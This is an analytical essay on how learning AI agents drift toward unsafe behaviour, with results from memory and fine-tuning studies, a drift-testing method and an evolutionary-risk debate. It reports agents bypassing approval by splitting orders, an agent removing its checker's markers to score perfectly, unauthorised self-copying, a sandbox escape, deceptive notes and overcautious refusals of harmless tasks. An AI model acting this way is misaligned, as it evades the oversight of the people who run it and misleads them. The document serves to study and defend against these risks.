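In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models a hand-written record of past actions and customer ratings, followed by a new request. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on 11 newer models, with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For ten of the models, the average share of unsafe responses was 10 to 20 percent without memory and 62.5 to 80 percent with it. GPT-5.2 went from 0 to 100 percent in customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in either condition, although zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The two teams share members and a laboratory, so this isn't an independent replication.

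Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, provide a more independent and more realistic test, because their agents gathered their own experience, all of it from harmless tasks. They tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, and the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. In a further experiment, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. The researchers also replaced the retrieved memories with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether a longer prompt was enough to cause the change. These are results for harmful web tasks:

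| Model | Before | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The content of the memories therefore mattered, not their length. But some of the rise occurred because the agent became more competent, not more willing to act unsafely. Zhao and colleagues found that in some cases that flipped from safe to unsafe, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. This explained 39 percent of Claude's flipped cases in household tasks and 9 percent in web tasks.

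Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested still newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave developer assistants up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes and checked whether the agents exposed passwords or similar credentials in 20 test tasks. Exposure rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10 percent (two tasks) on one platform and 30 percent (six tasks) on the other.

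Newer models do better in some of these tests, but none reliably avoids drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect result in Liu and colleagues' test but drifted in Zhao and colleagues', so a clean result on one benchmark is weak evidence of a clean result on another. Even the newest models tested have since been superseded. The tests measure whether an agent obeys harmful requests, leaks information or gives bad advice, and an agent can get worse on all of these without becoming selfish in Hendrycks's sense.

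### How memory leads an agent astray

**Feedback can reward the wrong thing.** Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users and tested it every ten rounds. It stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned that refunds earn high ratings. The ratings were a wrong target of the kind in Lo and Zhao's model.

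In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such feedback separately. They gave agents a mixture of sound and misleading memories, then simulated feedback from users who liked risky shortcuts and disliked caution. By the third round of tool-using tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 94.0 percent of cases with this feedback and 84.3 percent without it. Most of the unsafe behaviour came from the misleading memories rather than the feedback.

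**A lesson can be too broad.** Xie and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that learns from grateful users that coffee relieves headaches, then recommends far too much of it. The agents' notes in Zhao and colleagues' study had a subtler form of this fault. They came from successful harmless tasks and explained how to get things done, but seldom when to stop. The more of these notes an agent retrieved at once, the less safe it became.

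Models can also use memories in contexts where they shouldn't. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with long-term memories about a user. The median failure rate was 53 percent when the model should have kept a fact from one area of the user's life out of another, and 97 percent when a memory could lead the model to reinforce the user's biases.

**Summaries can drop qualifications.** In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an assistant has read two emails, one saying that an employee will receive £15,000 in severance pay and the other that a second employee will receive £25,000. Its memory software condenses these into a range for "European staff". When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which neither email mentions. Memory systems that often retrieved summaries tended to cause more violations than those that retrieved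 the original text.

Outsiders can also plant false memories, which can persist, spread and be hard to remove, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

### Forgetting safety training

When an agent's weights change, it can lose refusals that its developers trained into it, a form of catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing this, using Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of texts, and code. Some innocent-looking data can do more damage than others, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that examples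 with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats are among the worst.

Absolute-Zero became less safe after training on harmless data it wrote itself. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, its four versions started with safe-response rates of 64.0 to 70.5 percent and lost between 4.5 and 7.8 points. The two coding versions lost nearly all their refusals to write malicious code. When Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten training steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the customer-service agent's sudden collapse.

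Researchers have several explanations for why refusals are so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that its effect depends on a small share of the weights, and that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned from its much larger original dataset. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that routes requests to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to restore as well as to lose.

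The remedies tried so far have been only partly effective. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model from 59.5 to 62.75 percent on HarmBench, short of its original 64.0. *Unforgotten Safety* adapts continual-learning methods to protect refusals while a model learns something new. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat the notes in its memory as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, recovering a little over a quarter of the earlier drop. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders helped some models, had no effect on others and occasionally made things worse.

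### How to run a drift test

It isn't enough to watch whether an agent breaks more rules over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the energy company, as it approached collapse. Violations piled up, but they also piled up for an assistant with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. A drift test has to keep the questions the same while the agent changes:

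1. **Save the starting state.** Keep a copy of the agent's memory, instructions and code, and record the exact model version. If the weights can change, save those too.
2. **Choose a fixed set of tests.** Include requests the agent should refuse, decisions it should refer to a person, and harmless requests it should simply carry out. Keep the tests and the scoring code where the agent can't edit them, since a Darwin Gödel Machine agent earned a perfect score by removing its checker's markers.
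3. **Make two copies.** One learns from its work as usual. The other runs on the same model but never saves anything.
4. **Test both at intervals.** Zhao and colleagues did this every 20 steps, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues every 200 interactions. Use a read-only copy of the memory so that the agent doesn't learn from the tests.
5. **Compare with the original as well as the previous version.** A gradual decline can pass every comparison with the version before.
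6. **Remove the memory and test again.** This is the same deletion check as before. If the changed behaviour persists, restore the saved code and weights one at a time.

Suppose a company tests its purchasing agent with 400 orders that need a manager's approval. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows how many orders the agent places without asking:

| | At the start | After three months | After removing the memory |
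|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that learns | 20 (5%) | 48 (12%) | 22 (5.5%) |
| Copy that doesn't learn | 20 (5%) | 26 (6.5%) | Not applicable |

The second copy also got slightly worse, although it learned nothing. Random variation in its answers could explain that, or a small change to the model by the provider. The effect of learning is therefore the gap between the copies, 12 − 6.5 = 5.5 points, and not the full rise of 7. A standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance:

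standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.065 × 0.935 / 400) = 0.020, or 2.0 points

A gap of more than about two standard errors, here 4.1 points, would be unusual if learning had no effect, so the company should take this one seriously. With only 100 test orders and the same percentages, the threshold would be 8.2 points, and the gap could easily be luck. In the last column, removing the agent's notes returns its behaviour to about where it started, which suggests that the change is in the notes.

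The calculation treats the test orders as independent, so 400 slight variations on ten orders would give much weaker evidence. It also covers only one learning agent. A single generous rating made the customer-service agent drift, and another copy might never have received that rating. To find out whether a design tends to drift, the company would have to let several copies learn separately and compare them.

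### When learning makes agents safer

Liu and colleagues also report a case in which an agent's changes to itself appear to have helped. They let OpenClaw agents, which can rewrite the file that holds their core instructions, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 23 to 13 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and one fewer attack succeeded against each of the other two models.

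Some agents also correct their memories. Xie and colleagues gave agents a safety prompt and a tool for fixing misleading entries. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of unsafe answers then fell from 43.5 percent in the first round to 25.9 percent in the third, but Qwen3-32B's rose from 65.7 to 76.0 percent with the same tool.

When Zhao and colleagues included past refusals in an agent's memory, it carried out far fewer harmful requests than an agent that remembered only completing them. It also completed fewer harmless tasks, because it had become too cautious. A drift test with only harmful requests would have shown the improvement but missed this loss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes another system, EchoSafe, which uses memories of earlier cases to adjust its safety decisions, but cautions that its results with images and text may not hold for text-only agents.

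Even changes to the weights can either increase or reduce misbehaviour. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, but *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* cites evidence that further training on harmless data can suppress this wider misbehaviour.

How an agent's behaviour changes seems to depend heavily on what it learns from. On Moltbook, 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety, which Liu and colleagues think may explain why the rewritten file made models more careful. An agent that spent the same two days reading about how to get round approval rules might have rewritten its instructions very differently.

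## Rerunning the Darwinian risk argument for learning agents

The purchasing agent learned to split large orders to avoid approval. The software may discard this lesson when the session ends, the agent may keep it in its own notes, or the operator may copy those notes to other agents. Which of these happens affects how well each of Hendrycks's four premises holds: competition, the three conditions for selection, selfish traits, and loss of control.

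### One trick in three settings

If the software discards the lesson, selection acts on models, much as Hendrycks described. It can spread a readiness to discover the trick, though not the trick itself, which is another example of the Baldwin effect. A model that works out order-splitting within minutes will look faster in every session than one that never does, so the company may prefer it.

If a lesson stays with the agent that learned it, the population becomes more varied, because each agent learns from different suppliers and managers. But the lesson is still lost when that agent is shut down. This case strengthens the premise about control the most, because after a year the agent knows which suppliers deliver late and which exceptions each department expects, and the company will be reluctant to switch it off.

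If the operator copies the notes, learned habits can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and selection can build on them over many generations. But selection favors a habit only if it helps an agent get copied. An operator who copied the agents that managers complained about least would select against order-splitting once managers noticed it.

| Premise | Learning discarded | Learning kept by one agent | Learning copied to others |
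|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Much as before | Companies gain by not checking what agents learn | Companies also gain by copying the fastest learners |
| Three conditions | Models meet them, learned habits don't | Learned habits vary but end with the agent | Learned habits can meet them too |
| Selfish traits | Selection can favour a readiness to learn them | An agent may learn them, but selection can't build on them | Selection can build on them if they help agents get copied |
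| Control | Each session starts from the tested weights | Memory makes the agent costly to replace | A bad habit may spread faster than people can remove it |

The entries on competition reflect the cost of checking the notes that agents save. If a hundred agents each save five notes a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes almost 17 hours a day. That is about two full-time jobs, so a rival that skips the checks saves two salaries.

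### Does learning leave selection less to do?

Learning can make rivals more alike, as it does in Lo and Zhao's model. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, makes the related argument that when improvements pass freely between lineages, lines of descent mix and selection has less effect.

The best counterexample to this is bacteria, which often pass genes to unrelated neighbours, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, but still readily evolve resistance to antibiotics. Among agents that share skills, selection might act on the skill files, so that the most appealing ones spread from agent to agent.

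Operators have good reason to copy the agents that do best, and copying a whole memory folder is easier than picking out the lessons worth keeping. Changes that nobody copies die out, which also seems to weaken the argument, but they can still do a lot of damage before operators retire the agent.

A company that can improve an agent in place may replace it less often, which slows selection. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a harmful habit, and agents with the habit leave twice as many copies per round of replacement as the rest. They make up half the population after 6.6 rounds, which takes about 11 months with a round every seven weeks and about six and a half years with one a year. But slower replacement also makes the habit slower to remove. If the operator later favours well-behaved agents by the same margin, the habit takes just as long to fall back to 1 percent. There is also little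 sign so far that memory has slowed the replacement of the underlying models.

Finally, people steer much of what agents learn, since they write the instructions, set the rewards and rate the results. They often steer badly, as when the customer-service agent learned from its users' ratings to grant unreasonable refunds. Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with domesticated animals is the most developed argument that steering matters even when done badly.

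### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, to show that selection acts on AI. He then concludes that AIs will be selfish by relying on what tends to happen under blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants succeed with a purpose in mind. Whether selection is blind has little effect on whether evolution occurs, but it strongly affects which traits evolve. For example, breeders made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

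They compare blind and guided evolution using Darwinian spaces, a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Each dimension is one respect in which a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Marginal cases include slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations, and most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but don't mutate.

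Boudry and Friederich give most weight to a further dimension, the amount of intelligent direction. Engineers direct evolution when they choose which changes to try and again when they choose which results to keep. The choice of results matters more, because even random changes will end up serving the chooser's purposes. Applied to agents that learn and then get copied, the framework gives roughly this picture:

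| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | Agents that learn and get copied |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for files, partial for exports and retraining |
| Sources of inheritance | One or two parents | Parents, shared stores and public skills |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from one note to a rewritten program |
| Origin of changes | Undirected mutation | Feedback, instructions and the model's own output |
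| What decides success | The surrounding environment | Mostly operators and buyers |

Learning therefore moves agents further from the textbook case of natural selection, which supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that it is a poor guide to AI. But learning does not make the agents safe, and Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that a weapon whose makers select for lethality is fully domesticated in their sense.

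They also answer the objection that market competition leaves people no choice. Like Hendrycks, they cite aviation, and they add nuclear power, which also became safer despite competition. They credit consumer demand and legal liability as well as regulation. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it can fail in many more ways than a reactor and engineers understand its workings less well. Learning agents add a further difficulty, because their failures can be much harder to notice than a plane crash. A purchasing agent can split orders for months before anyone looks.

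### Is control over copying enough?

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems stay domesticated as long as people decide which ones to copy, release and retire. A system that copied itself without supervision would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be gravely dangerous.

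The test suits animals because what a dog learns isn't in its genes. If a gentle dog learns to bite the postman, its puppies aren't born with the habit, whereas a forked agent starts with everything its parent learned.

Suppose a company runs 100 purchasing agents and controls every copy. Each agent has a 2 percent chance per month of learning to split orders so that they don't need approval. After three months, about 6 agents do it. The company then keeps its 20 fastest agents and replaces the other 80 with four copies of each. The six agents that split orders are all among the fastest, because they never wait for approval. The share of agents that split orders therefore rises from 6 to 30 percent in one round, although no agent has copied itself.

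The company could have prevented the jump by testing for order-splitting before it made the copies. Six agents would still have been splitting orders in the meantime, and no control over copying can stop that. So how well an operator can control reproduction is limited by how well it knows how each agent has changed. In the unreviewed preprint *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) adds that selection can push a population past a safety limit even if no agent changes, and that controlling reproduction does not by itself protect human interests.

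Boudry and Friederich also see no reason to expect blind selection in AI systems that direct their own improvement, since an intelligent system would choose its changes with some foresight. That seems right, and it protects their thesis about natural selection. But it is much less reassuring about safety, because the system would be choosing the changes instead of people.

### Breeders and ecosystems

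Learning strengthens the Darwinian argument if it creates more variation among agents than testers saw. Suppose a developer tests one model, and a year later 10,000 agents with different memories run on it. If learning has made one in a thousand of them dangerous, there are about ten dangerous agents, and a test of 100 randomly chosen agents would miss them all about 90% of the time. Ten may be enough for selection to act on if they are the agents that operators most want to copy.

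The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the broader case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in April 2026. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

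Their evidence comes partly from digital evolution. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites appeared, which skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts became resistant, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded the groups that cooperated. Nobody had programmed any of this. Tierra is good evidence about what happens in such an ecosystem, but because Ray designed its programs to copy themselves, it is weak evidence that commercial agents are about to enter one.

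The paper's discussion of inheritance is its most relevant part for learning agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to write learned improvements into a form their successors inherit. They also point to model merges and small added modules such as LoRA, which let developers keep and recombine useful changes. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research contrasts this with organisms, which must wait for useful random mutations, and quotes Steels calling the potential speed "deeply alarming".

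Lo and Zhao's results make such fast adaptation plausible, but it is alarming only if the agents adapt toward something bad for people. Inherited learning would also let an operator spread a correction, such as a rule against splitting orders, to every agent by the next day.

Catching what agents learn after release takes continued testing, which brings back the cost of checking that competition discourages. In a letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a deployed system for five things:

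- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code can pass to those instances.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among them, such as rewards, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world through a browser, a command line or cloud services.

They also want developers to keep lineage records for memories and tools as well as models. With such records, the company with the order-splitting agents could have traced 30 cases back to six. Rana and Singh sum up the safety question as "Can this system become a lineage?" An agent that doesn't share its lessons with other agents would mostly pass their test, but it could still drift.

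### The exchange with Boudry

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the comparison with domestication. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. *PNAS* published a condensed version as a letter in July 2026, with a response.

One objection is that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people stay in charge because they have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. This is a good answer to the idea that ability alone brings a desire to dominate, but it applies less well to agents with tools. A chess program can't change who tests it or which programs its owners keep, whereas a purchasing agent that learns the wrong lesson can bypass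 its supervisors when it places orders.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify openly published models, which they think resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry points out that thousands of independent breeders produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds. With so many different preferences, he thinks one selfish type is less likely to take over. That depends on how different the preferences are. If nearly every buyer wants an agent that asks fewer questions, thousands of breeders will select for that same trait.

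In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation), and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, some of them without authorisation, by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They say these results are not yet a consequence of evolution but would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. The Brighter Side of News, reporting on their April paper, says that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves. The two statements may be compatible, because copying files to another machine is much easier than keeping the copies running without human help.

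In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that testing by behaviour carries some risk but says that breeders always worked this way, since for millennia they knew nothing about genes. That is true but only partly comforting, because *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions domesticated potatoes that became poisonous when a dormant gene switched back on. People mostly have to rely on behaviour to judge learned changes in the weights, but they can also read a notes file or a code edit before they copy it.

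The dispute about deception matters even more for learning agents. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks that apparent deception in language models is an imitation of human text. He argues that real deception requires something that stands to gain from it, as genes do because they spread or disappear according to their effects. He writes that a deployed language model has no such stake, since "nothing about its future propagation depends on" how well it deceives anyone.

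This fits reasonably well for an agent that forgets everything after each session, but not for one whose notes the operator copies whenever its results look good. If a note about hiding failed orders improves those results, the note spreads because it deceives people. By Boudry's own standard, the note then stands to gain, even if the agent wants nothing. Lasting memory and copying make this possible, but how often it happens is an open question.

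Boudry also says that selfish drives would have to be programmed in or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a thousand generations would take about seven months, so the number of generations offers little protection. The stronger part of his reply is that people set Composer's rewards, so its selection isn't blind.

The two sides are fairly close on policy. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle has often caused harm, for example when countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots much smaller than the risk from the disease. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If some escaped anyway, he would expect a long arms race like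 the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt down the escaped ones.

### Agents that last because they are costly to replace

Even if nobody copies any agents and companies only decide which ones to keep, some theorists would count this as selection. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has argued that evolutionary fitness is fundamentally about persistence, with reproduction as one way to achieve it. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has argued that survival alone can make traits that aid survival more common, even among things that never reproduce. Boudry and Friederich similarly list empires and societies, which grow at different rates without clearly having offspring, as marginal Darwinian cases.

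An agent with a long memory could persist in this way. Suppose 10 agents out of 100 hold so much undocumented knowledge that companies retire only 2 percent of them a month, compared with 10 percent of the others. After two years, about 6 of the 10 and about 7 of the other 90 remain. The share of agents that are hard to replace has risen from 10 to 46 percent, even though no agent was copied.

The proportions do shift in favour of agents that people find hard to remove. But persistence did not make any agent harder to replace than it was at the start. Cumulative adaptation requires improvements that build on one another, and copying makes a great difference to that process.

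Suppose an agent must make five discoveries, one after another, to make itself nearly impossible to remove, and that each month it has a 1 percent chance of making the next one. If the operator gives every agent a copy of each new discovery, a hundred agents together have a 63 percent chance of making the next one in any month, and all five take about eight months. Without copying, each agent has to make all five by itself. The chance that any of the hundred does so within two years is about 1 in 2,800, even if the operator retires none of them.

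Learning from good feedback can change that. If an agent had a 30 percent chance per month of making the next discovery, it would need about 17 months to make all five alone. Its behaviour would then become steadily better adapted without any copying, but the cause would be learning, and persistence would only provide the time for it. The exception is selection among an agent's own notes, which can go through more rounds if the agent lasts longer.

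### Harm without selection

Harmful habits can also appear without competition between agents, as they did in Composer and the customer-service agent. If every purchasing agent learned from the same kind of feedback to split orders, the whole population would get worse through transformational change alone.

Boudry and Friederich count deception as Darwinian only if AI systems become slightly more selfish over many generations while designers fail to select against it, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect that. Their argument doesn't cover deception that arises in some other way. They add that knowing natural selection wasn't to blame would be small consolation in a catastrophe.

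They also set aside instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Boudry considers it weak and speculative, but it doesn't depend on selection, so refuting Hendrycks would not refute it. A reader's comment under Boudry's later essay raises a more concrete case, the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter thinks the boundary between domesticated and feral AI is collapsing. But the account describes no generations of agents or inherited differences between them, so it is better evidence that capable agents can do harm without evolving than that they are evolving.

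To find the right remedy, an operator could separate learning from selection by running four groups of 100 purchasing agents for a year. Two groups can save what they learn and two can't. In one group of each kind, the operator copies the fastest agents. In the other, it copies agents at random. Here are some invented results, for groups that each start with 20 agents that split orders:

| Can agents save what they learn? | Which agents does the operator copy? | Agents that split orders after a year |
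|---|---|---|
| Yes | The fastest | 50 |
| Yes | Random ones | 44 |
| No | The fastest | 23 |
| No | Random ones | 20 |

Learning alone adds 24 agents and selection alone adds 3. The other 3 appear only when both operate, because selection then spreads what agents have learned. With results like these, the operator should fix the feedback and check the notes, since a better rule for choosing which agents to copy would prevent at most 6 of the 30 new cases. If selection alone added 24 and learning alone added 3, selection would explain most of the change, and the operator should start with the rule for copying.
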